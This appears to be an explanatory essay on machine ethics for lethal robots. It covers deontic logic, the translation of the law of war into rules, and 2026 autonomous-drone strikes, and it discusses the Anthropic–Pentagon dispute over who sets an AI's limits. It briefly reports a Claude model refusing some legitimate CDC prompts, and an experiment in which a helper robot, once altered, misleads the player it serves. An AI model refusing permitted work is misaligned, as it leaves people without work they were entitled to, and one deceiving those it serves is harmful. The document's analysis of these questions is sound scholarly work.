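# Machine ethics for lethal robots: holding military, police and hospital systems to their overseers' ethical code

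## The question and the terms it needs

Machine ethics combines philosophy and engineering to study how to make machines behave in ways people can accept as ethical. Some of its hardest cases are robots that can kill, or let someone die, without a person choosing each act. Armies have begun to use such robots as weapons, and researchers have also imagined them in hospitals and police forces. The practical problem is to build a robot that acts only within limits set by the people responsible for it, and to have good reason to trust those limits before anyone switches it on.

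In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute asked how people can ensure that robots always behave correctly, and how they can know this ahead of time, through reasons stated in clear English. They also asked how anyone can know in advance that a robot will stay within the ethical codes its human overseers affirm. Overseers are the people who choose the robot's ethical code and answer for its use: commanders, police chiefs, hospital boards and the states behind them. The ethical code is the set of principles and rules stating what is permissible, obligatory and forbidden for the robot. Some people thought the questions had no good answer, including the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose reply the paper sums up as "We can't!"

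Whether a robot could be moral in its own right is a separate question. Answering it would require settling whether a machine can understand right and wrong, act for moral reasons or deserve blame, and philosophers disagree about all three. The question of 2006 can be answered without settling any of them. A lift that will not move while its doors are open protects its passengers without understanding why their lives matter, and a robot could in principle keep to a code in the same way. In the lecture slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) called machines "such dim reasoners" that humans would have to help them, but also argued that logic could keep their actions within a code.

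Because the two questions are separate, a robot can follow a bad code perfectly. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among ethical theories, and one of the codes in their own hospital example is a harsh utilitarian one. A robot that followed it would kill a patient so that five others could have organs. An answer to their question therefore puts the moral burden of choosing a good code on the overseers, who must also be able to state what they want. The three researchers recommended that engineers build no robots for life-or-death situations where nobody can express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

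### Which machines the question concerns

An autonomous lethal robot is a machine that, once activated, can select and carry out a lethal action without a human choosing that particular action. The definition depends on what the machine does, regardless of its shape, its intelligence or whether its software learns. This definition is so broad that it almost covers landmines. The US Department of Defense directive that governs American policy on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes them by name.

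A military example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that since the early 1990s has been able to detect an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition, although it is meant to destroy equipment and would kill only people who happened to be nearby. For policing we have to invent an example, such as an armed robot that officers send into a building after a gunman and that fires when its software classifies a person as about to shoot. For intensive care, Bringsjord and his co-authors describe a robot that looks after a patient on life support and can turn that support off.

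The term "autonomous lethal robot" has to be distinct from "autonomous weapon" because the hospital robot carries no weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets from sensor data after a human has activated it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes how this works, following the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes the law of war. Sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares them with a target profile that people defined beforehand. The user therefore may not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. This is why the words "in advance" matter. If nobody will be looking at the particular strike, any judgement the overseers want applied to it must already be in the machine or in the decision to launch it.

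### Four levels of human involvement

Suppose an army sends a drone to attack a supply truck. If the drone is under remote control, a pilot watches the video, steers it and carries out the attack. Software may steady the aircraft or find the route, but the pilot carries out every lethal act.

When a human must approve each action, software may find the truck and propose it as a target, but the drone attacks only after an operator has selected that truck. The Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous, including those that home in by themselves on a target the operator has picked. Much of the "AI targeting" in Ukraine is semi-autonomous in this sense. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the standard arrangement, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator designates the target, and software keeps the drone locked onto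 it for the final seconds after jamming has cut the radio link.

Under human supervision with a veto, the drone selects the truck and attacks unless the operator stops it. American policy treats this operator-supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon, and it also counts as an autonomous lethal robot whenever its action can kill. The veto depends on the link and the time available, so an operator who has lost the signal or has only half a second to respond cannot use it in practice.

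At the last level, the operator decides to launch the drone, and no human approves or vetoes what it does after that. The same levels apply to a hospital ventilator. A nurse may operate it, confirm each change it proposes, watch it and be ready to stop it, or leave it to run unsupervised.

Writers often call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop", though Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories. American policy does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025) wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems* partly to correct the common misunderstanding that it does. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they may do when they authorise a weapon rather than at each shot. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before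 formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised weapons that defend a manned base against incoming materiel. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended must break off or get further operator input. These rules may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

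The levels are harder to tell apart in the field than on paper. American policy lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. In a case described by Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search the area for single tanks, it is doubtful that anyone selected those targets. The same drone could also sit at different levels under different orders. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to engage.

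### What a code can require

Every ethical code for a robot classifies actions as obligatory, forbidden or permissible. The robot must perform obligatory actions and must not perform forbidden ones, and any action that is not forbidden is permissible. Forbidding an action means making it obligatory to refrain from it, and in a consistent code every obligatory action is also permissible. Deontic logic is formal logic with operators for these notions. If O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*", then *p* is forbidden when O(not-*p*) holds and permissible when it does not.

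Bringsjord and colleagues require a robot to take only permissible actions and to perform all the relevant actions that are obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts among them. The second condition matters because a robot that never moves will satisfy the first under many codes. That robot would break the code on a hospital ward where giving a patient pain relief is obligatory, even though it might be thought the safest robot in a war.

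For military robots, much of the code comes from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which is the set of international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a related rule protects soldiers who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds. Engineers often call the task of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones "discrimination."

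Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. An attack on a lawful target may therefore be lawful even if it is likely to kill civilians. The rule requires comparing two forecasts in different units, civilian lives and military advantage. In police law, "proportionality" refers to a different test.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking that the target is what it seems, choosing the weapon and timing to limit harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a drone that has no radio link, because nobody can call it back. Either the drone must be able to abort the attack itself, or the people launching it must be confident that nothing relevant will change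 during the flight.

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and how a military unit may or must use force on a given mission. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. For instance, a commander might rule out all strikes near a hospital, including some that the law would allow. Under the American directive, the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Building the rules into the robot is a way to help them meet that duty and does not transfer it to the robot.

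Two research programmes gave the field its basic designs. At Rensselaer, Arkoudas and Bringsjord had working implementations by 2005. The 2006 paper, partly funded by the US Air Force's research laboratory, stated the general method, in which a robot performs only actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic its overseers have selected. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began publishing a design for military robots in 2007. In his design, a component called the ethical governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons and blocks any lethal action that would break the stored rules.

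### Autonomous weapons in use in 2026

The best-documented case so far is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to Hindustan Times, which drew on a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely propane tanks of a type it had been trained to recognise. The drone instead hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, and three civilians died.

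The evidence is unusually good for such a case because the drones' Nvidia minicomputers were unencrypted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators could examine the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code specifying which classes of object to attack. But the evidence comes from one side in the war, through Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that studied the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the deaths the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

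How much the machine decided is debatable. People chose the petrol station, and software chose the aim point there. That could be described as homing on a target that humans had selected, but the accounts treat the final choice as the drone's own, and without antennas on the drone, nobody could approve or veto that choice after launch. The deaths came from a failure to clear a building, not from software picking out people to kill.

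The evidence for other reports is weaker. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian drone in combat use since February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had lately tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. If these reports are right, both armies have gone beyond the last level of human involvement, and Ukraine's did so against people two years before Zaporizhzhia. Analysts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* were more cautious about how autonomous drones can become. One expected operators to remain necessary even in the medium term, because an error on a long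 unsupervised flight could turn a drone against friendly forces or civilians.

In mid-2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no official statement that it had not. On 30 September the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes the command as dedicated to building and providing autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. The announcement is evidence of intent but little evidence of present use. Talks among states in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a decision to negotiate binding rules.

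Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, reported after those talks that for many individual attacks, public information does not establish how far a human was involved. The oldest such dispute concerns the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A United Nations report of 2021 led some analysts to conclude that it had attacked retreating fighters autonomously, but its manufacturer rejects that reading. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January and that a human makes the decision to use the technology. That decision may not include choosing each target, and the tenfold figure does not separate strikes in which a person designated the target from any in which software did. A drone whose software designates targets can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that relies on a person to do so. They differ in their software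 and orders, and investigators may be able to read the software only if they recover it from the wreckage.

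## Choosing the code and writing it for a machine

A drone's software and its orders usually come from different people, who may disagree about what the drone should be allowed to do. States make the law of war through treaties and custom, and a legislature can add to it by banning a type of weapon. A defence ministry sets policy for its forces, and a commander issues rules of engagement for each mission. The manufacturer decides what the sensors can detect and which settings a user can change. If the drone relies on an AI model from another company, that company also influences the ethical code through how it trains the model and the terms of its contract. Manufacturers and software suppliers are only partly overseers, because they help shape the code but seldom answer for how others use the machine.

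Disagreement about prohibitions is fairly easy to handle. Suppose the law forbids attacks on civilians, a commander forbids all strikes inside a town, and a supplier forbids strikes that no human has approved. The robot can obey all three by taking only the actions that they all permit, though this may leave it with little to do.

Conflicts between obligations are harder to resolve. Suppose a hospital's protocol obliges a robot to give a patient a certain dose of morphine, but the manufacturer has set a lower maximum. If *p* is giving that dose, deontic logic writes the two obligations as O(*p*) and O(not-*p*), and the robot must break one of them. The code therefore has to rank its authors. A commander's orders rank below the law, but a company that sells software to an army has no settled rank.

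### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fought over this in public and in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

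Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails do not exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. He also agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On weapons, the two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who could decide what Claude should do.

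Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage national security systems, and accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later told the court that at a meeting in December the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A supplier that could grant or refuse such exceptions would be part of the decision to strike. But Judge Rita Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage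 policy.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statute. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government under the other statute on 25 September. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a 2–1 decision that lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that whether the company was a supply chain risk depended on its actions, regardless of motive.

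Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

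The two rulings also describe Anthropic's restrictions differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the usage policy for military work as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivery, and it had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The appeals majority stressed the company's own admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until the company and its partners resolved the problem. The difference matters to anyone writing a code because a user can break a contractual limit and face a lawsuit, whereas a limit in the model takes effect even if the user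 objects and may surprise a user who did not know about it.

Both sides also drew on the unpredictability of AI models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested at the hearing that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify the Pentagon's view that there was a risk. Anthropic had cited unreliability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the main remaining difference between Claude and its competitors is distrust of the company.

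The Pentagon has a reasonable claim to the final word. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can also remove a president, but they have no such power over a software company. But Anthropic may know better than any officer where its model fails, and it cannot act on that knowledge if it must permit every lawful use. In *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Varona (2026) reported the company's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

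Neither court decided who should write the ethical code for an autonomous weapon. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. A supplier that refuses keeps its own model out of a weapon, but the weapon can still be built unless every other capable supplier also refuses and the buyer cannot build the software itself.

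### Choosing between ethical theories

Overseers who agree on who has the last word may still disagree about ethics. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of ethical theory to the overseers. The code could be based on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall effect on well-being; Kant's ethics, in which some duties hold whatever the consequences; or divine command theory, in which God's commands determine what is right.

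The overseers could also blend theories. The three researchers give the example of a hospital code that is utilitarian about doses of painkillers and duty-based about mercy killing. To choose a dose, the robot would compare the expected relief with the expected harm, such as slowed breathing, and pick the dose with the best balance. It would make no such comparison for mercy killing, so if the code forbids killing patients, the robot could not kill one however much suffering that would relieve.

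The blend's rules can conflict when one action belongs to both categories. A large dose of morphine may relieve a dying patient's pain and also shorten his life. The robot must weigh benefits against harms if it classifies the injection as pain relief, but must refuse if it classifies it as killing. Some doctors and theologians would appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which can allow a harm that someone foresees but does not intend. To apply that doctrine, a robot would need some substitute for intention. The overseers might write that any dose with more than a 1% risk of causing death falls under the rule on killing. Choosing that number would be an ethical decision, because it would determine how much pain some patients suffer before they die.

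Bringsjord and colleagues call the basic concepts behind a code, such as times, events, actions and agents, "ethics-free". That is true of the order of events in time but doubtful for a list of actions when different ethical theories govern different actions, because deciding what counts as "killing" is then part of the ethical decision.

The law of war is already a blend of this kind. No military gain makes it lawful to target civilians, so distinction works like a strict duty, while proportionality requires a comparison of consequences. An army could therefore use the same method without first settling which theory is true. But the method is not completely neutral, because moral particularists, who deny that right action follows from general principles, could not write down the code they want. The researchers also expected any ethical theory to treat harm to humans as unacceptable except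 in extreme cases, but the method does not ensure that the overseers' code will do so.

### Translating a prohibition: "Do not attack hospitals"

A logic-based robot needs every word of a rule such as "do not attack hospitals" defined, whereas a soldier fills in much of the meaning from experience. Bringsjord and colleagues divide the information the robot needs into three sets of formulas: the code itself, general truths (for instance, that if moment A is later than B, and B is later than C, then A is later than C), and particular facts about the place where the robot works, such as a floor plan. They wrote in 2006 that machines could not work directly with rules in ordinary language. Language models now accept such rules, but this leaves the interpretation to the model.

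A first attempt at the rule might be:

For every object *x*, if Hospital(*x*), then O(not-Attack(*x*)).

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, so returning fire counts as an attack. The programmers must still decide whether Attack(*x*) means aiming at *x* or causing damage to *x*. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike hit an apartment building on the way to its aim point. A rule about aim points would have let it proceed, while a rule about damage would have stopped it only if the software could have predicted the collision.

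The definition of "hospital" is wide. The same treaty protects civilian and military medical units, including mobile and temporary ones. If the robot relies on a list of coordinates, it will miss a clinic that opened yesterday in a school basement. Under the first attempt, an attack on the clinic would break no rule that the robot could apply, because the robot cannot establish that the building is a hospital. The overseers could reverse the burden of proof:

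For every object *x*, unless the robot can establish not-Hospital(*x*), O(not-Attack(*x*)).

This version protects the clinic but also rules out attacks on many buildings that are lawful targets. The programmers cannot tell from the English sentence which version to write, so the overseers have to choose.

The sentence also doesn't cover strikes near a hospital. The law sets no fixed distance around a hospital, and the rules on proportionality and precautions govern strikes on lawful targets nearby. A commander can set a distance in the rules of engagement, but someone must then decide whether to measure it from the walls or from the edge of the grounds. The distance should also depend on the weapon. If its fragments can injure people 60 metres away and it usually lands within 20 metres of its aim point, a margin of 80 metres will usually be enough. Because the weapon sometimes lands farther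 off, whoever sets the margin accepts some chance of hitting the hospital.

Finally, a hospital can lose its protection. This happens only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and the attacker must normally give a warning and allow a reasonable time for the acts to stop. Wounded soldiers in the beds do not remove the protection, and neither do guards with light weapons for defending themselves and their patients. With *t* for time, a closer translation is:

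For every object *x* and time *t*, if the robot cannot establish not-Hospital(*x*), then O(not-Attack(*x*, *t*)), unless HarmfulUse(*x*, *t*) and WarningExpired(*x*, *t*).

No camera can show that a warning has expired, so a person or a reliable record has to supply that fact. To evaluate HarmfulUse, the robot must distinguish a sentry at the gate from a machine-gun crew on the roof. Even when both conditions hold, the patients inside keep their own protection, and the robot must still satisfy proportionality and precautions.

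The overseers can avoid much of this work by dropping the exception. A robot that never attacks hospitals follows a rule stricter than the law, and its programmers don't have to define harmful use or track warnings. But soldiers under fire from a hospital would have to wait for a human to decide. This seems a good tradeoff for a first generation of robots, since a robot that misapplied the exception could kill a ward full of patients.

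A proof can show that a robot obeys its formulas, but not that the formulas mean what the overseers intended. People have to check that by reading the rules and trying them on difficult cases, and the overseers will need lawyers and soldiers as well as logicians to do it.

### Translating a standard: "excessive" harm

"Do not attack hospitals" is hard to translate because it has many parts. Proportionality poses a further difficulty because its central word, "excessive", has no agreed measure. The 1977 treaty counts only military advantage that is "concrete and direct".

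An engineer might write *H* for the expected civilian harm and *A* for the expected military advantage, and forbid an attack whenever *H* is greater than *k* times *A*. Each of the three symbols is hard to define. *H* must combine deaths, injuries and damaged buildings into one number. If it is an average over possible outcomes, a strike certain to kill two civilians has the same *H* as a strike with a 10% chance of killing 20, since 0.1 × 20 = 2. The treaty does not specify whether a commander should treat the two strikes as equal.

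*A* depends on facts that the robot may not have. Destroying an ammunition truck brings little advantage if a ceasefire begins in an hour, but a great deal if the truck is supplying guns that are shelling a town, and the truck looks the same in both cases. The constant *k* would set how much civilian harm a unit of military advantage can justify, but no treaty or court has given it a value. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal in 2000 expected human rights lawyers and experienced commanders to weigh the two sides differently. It resorted to the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", whom a robot cannot consult.

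A commander can judge the advantage of destroying a target before the mission and leave the robot only the estimate of civilian harm. The robot would then need to detect when the commander's judgement had gone out of date. Overseers can also set a ceiling on expected civilian harm, for example by forbidding any strike that the robot predicts will harm even one civilian. A ceiling is much easier to program, but it doesn't weigh the harm against the military advantage. With a ceiling of five deaths, a robot could kill four civilians to destroy a single radio and still comply with its code, although the attack would almost certainly be unlawful. A ceiling therefore works best at or near zero, where it allows few unlawful attacks, although it also forbids many lawful ones.

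Published attempts to formalise these rules have mostly left the hardest judgements to someone else. Arkin's ethical governor stores prohibitions from the law of war and obligations from the rules of engagement, but it judges proportionality using a table of acceptable harm that people must fill in. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), by Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, sets out the legal tests for targeting and the variables they need, and sketches a hypothetical system that would apply them. Such a framework can show what information is missing and keep a robot from skipping a test, but it does not provide an agreed way to weigh lives against military advantage. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a battlefield code to protect non-combatants except perhaps in "certain very special cases", which they did not specify, and they worked out their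 detailed example for a hospital instead.

### Wicked codes

Overseers could translate a wicked code perfectly. For example, a government might declare members of an ethnic minority lawful targets and require its robots to shoot them. A neutral method offers no grounds for rejecting this code, and the robots would follow it more dependably than human soldiers.

The objection is serious because some soldiers refuse criminal orders, and others delay, miss on purpose or tell the press. A government that wants to massacre civilians has to worry about such resistance, but it wouldn't with obedient robots. Under a decent code, the same obedience would be valuable, since soldiers commit many war crimes by breaking such a code out of fear, anger or revenge. Whether robots bound to a code would make war better or worse therefore depends heavily on who has them. A formal code would at least record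 what the overseers wanted, which could help prosecutors if they ever obtained it.

Vanderelst and Winfield made a sharper version of the objection in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). They programmed a robot to help a player, also a robot, win a simple guessing game. The helper predicted the results of its actions and chose actions that would benefit the player. After small changes to how it valued those results, it competed against the player or misled the player into losing. They argued that to help people, a robot must know what is good for them, and that it could use the same knowledge to harm them. They concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that governance backed by legislation is necessary.

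The experiment is small, but it is enough to support the argument. The argument applies most directly to robots that search for the best outcome, because someone can reverse what counts as best. It is weaker against a component that only blocks actions, because removing that component from an armed drone leaves the army with the same drone it would have had if the component had never been added. Even so, software that recognises hospitals in order to spare them could also help a malicious commander find them.

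Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, had already proposed a defence against part of this danger. They imagined terrorists stealing a NATO robot with excellent ethical controls. If the controls are just another program running above the operating system, the thieves can remove them and keep the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore wanted every robot's operating system to contain an "ethical substrate" separating all higher-level software from the sensors and motors. Every planned action, and ideally every new or updated module, would have to pass through this layer.

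They also put the controls there because two programs that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In their demonstration, a robot looks after a poor patient. One module obliges it to meet the patient's needs, and another adds the information that the patient needs money and the robot has no legal way to get any. The robot also has information that it could get the money by selling drugs, which is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Checking each module separately reveals no problem. But when the robot combines the modules' declared obligations and prohibitions with its own knowledge, a theorem prover (a program that searches for logical proofs) derives a contradiction. The robot can then reject the newest module or look for the smallest change that makes the set consistent.

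This would help when overseers disagree, because a supplier's module could no longer override the hospital's code unnoticed. But finding a conflict is easier than resolving it well, and the overseers would still have to rank the rules. If "smallest" means the fewest changes, deleting the ban on illegal acts could be as small a repair as deleting the duty to meet the patient's needs.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that the system their own laboratory was helping to build did not meet their proposal's requirement. It used its ethical reasoning only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, so it would not apply that reasoning to an ethical problem it failed to detect. Embedding the controls also makes them harder to remove, but a capable enough thief could still replace the whole operating system.

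The substrate cannot stop wicked overseers, who have no need to tamper with the ethical layer because they decide what goes into it. A check for contradictions will not stop them either, since a code that obliges a robot to kill prisoners can be consistent. Deep embedding may even make matters worse, because if it makes a code hard for thieves to remove, a conscientious engineer will have just as much trouble removing a bad one.

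Legislation can restrain a police chief, a hospital board or a company that wants a wicked code, but it does much less to restrain a government that controls its own legislature and courts. The remaining checks on such a government are mostly human, such as foreign suppliers who refuse to sell it components and soldiers who refuse to launch the machines.

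## Acting only on proof that an action is permissible

Once the overseers have settled on a decent code, the robot still needs a way to stay within it. Bringsjord and colleagues would let it act only on proof that the action is permissible. A proof here is a series of steps from stored formulas to a conclusion. Each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it.

### The method step by step

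The overseers select an ethical code, *C*. Experts formalise *C* in a logic, *L*, and combine it with the general truths and local facts that the robot needs. Together these formulas make up the robot's theory, Γ. Programmers build the rules of *L* into a theorem prover. When the robot considers an action *a*, the prover tries to establish

Γ ⊢ Permissible(*a*),

where ⊢ means that the formula on its right is provable from the formulas on its left. If the prover succeeds, the robot may act. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers work out the answer, using software that lets them put queries to the prover and reason about the results.

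The overseers can supervise reasoning only if they can read it. The three researchers therefore recommended natural deduction, a style of proof close to the way mathematicians argue. It allows one, for example, to suppose the opposite of a claim and derive a contradiction. Many theorem-proving programs instead use resolution, which produces proofs that hardly anyone can follow.

The two target conditions are that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform all the relevant obligatory ones, ties and conflicts aside. Checking each action in advance ensures only the first. To meet the second, a robot must also look for duties it is not yet acting on.

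If a code consists entirely of prohibitions, such as bans on attacking hospitals and shooting prisoners, a robot that needs proof of permissibility would suspend itself before every action. The prover cannot derive that anything is permissible, because nothing in Γ implies that the list of prohibitions is complete. The overseers could add a rule that whatever the prover cannot show to be forbidden is permissible, but the robot could then take any action that the code failed to cover. For lethal actions, it seems safer to write out the permissions.

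Suspension works best where delay does little harm and someone is available to ask. A drone without a radio link has nobody to consult, and a bleeding patient may die while the overseers deliberate. In a later project for the US Office of Naval Research, Bringsjord planned to put more of the reasoning on board. As Rensselaer described it, a very fast ethical check on every decision would trigger slower, deeper reasoning when necessary. He argued that no finite set of rules written in advance could anticipate every situation in war. The example was a robot medic carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. It must decide whether to stop, and then whether it may cause him intense pain by applying traction that could save his life. On-board reasoning lets the robot continue when nobody can answer, but it removes the human check that the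 original method relied on for hard cases.

### Standard deontic logic

The simplest candidate for *L* is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It adds the operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary propositional logic. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", SDL has two rules of inference:

- If *P* is a theorem, infer O(*P*).
- From *P* and *P* → *Q*, infer *Q*. This rule is modus ponens.

It also has three axiom schemas, which are patterns for axioms:

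- A1: every tautology, meaning a formula such as "*P* or ¬*P*" that is true whatever *P* stands for.
- A2: O(*P* → *Q*) → (O(*P*) → O(*Q*)). If it ought to be that *P* implies *Q*, and *P* ought to be, then *Q* ought to be.
- A3: O(*P*) → ¬O(¬*P*). If *P* ought to be, then its opposite is not also something that ought to be.

The first rule applies only to theorems, not to observations, so a robot that sees a patient in pain cannot use it to infer that the patient ought to be in pain.

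A3 rules out conflicting obligations, but a code may still contain them, as the hospital code did when it required a dose of morphine above the manufacturer's limit. In SDL those two obligations contradict each other, and in classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction. The prover could then derive that the robot may give the dose, that it may withhold it, or that it may kill the patient.

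Sensors can cause the same problem. If one camera reports that a building is a hospital and another reports that it is not, and both reports enter Γ as facts, every attack becomes provably permissible. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, expected inconsistency to be almost unavoidable when many machines sense and report, and used an "adjudicator" program to settle conflicting reports. A robot that relies on classical proof needs something of this kind to prevent one faulty sensor from unlocking its weapons.

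### Adding agents and actions

Standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot govern a robot by itself because it has no way to represent agents or actions. It can express that a patient ought to receive pain relief, but not whether the duty falls on this robot, another robot or the nurse.

Bringsjord and his co-authors therefore turned to a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, for which the logician Murakami had supplied axioms in 2004. Its two main operators can be written as follows, with α standing for an agent:

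- Ought(α, *P*): α ought to see to it that *P*.
- Sees(α, *P*): α sees to it that *P*.

Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, argued against replacing the first operator with O(Sees(α, *P*)), "it ought to be that α sees to it that *P*". Suppose that a drone can fire at a truck or hold its fire. Firing is worth 10 if it destroys the truck and hurts nobody else, but 0 if it kills a hidden civilian. Holding fire is worth 5 either way. The best outcome includes firing, so if what ought to be is whatever happens in the best outcome, it ought to be that the drone fires. But it doesn't follow that the drone ought to fire, because the drone cannot control whether a civilian is there.

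*Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) bases the agent's "ought" on dominance, an idea from decision theory. Roughly, one action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in at least one case. Neither of the drone's options dominates the other, so it has no duty to fire and no duty to hold. That is better than a duty to fire, but the verdict would be the same whether the probability of a hidden civilian was one in a million or 90%, so the overseers would need to add a rule about risk.

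The choice of logic is also less neutral than the choice of code was meant to be, because Horty's system ranks outcomes by value in a utilitarian way. Logicians have since built related systems without such values.

### Duties that arise after a wrong

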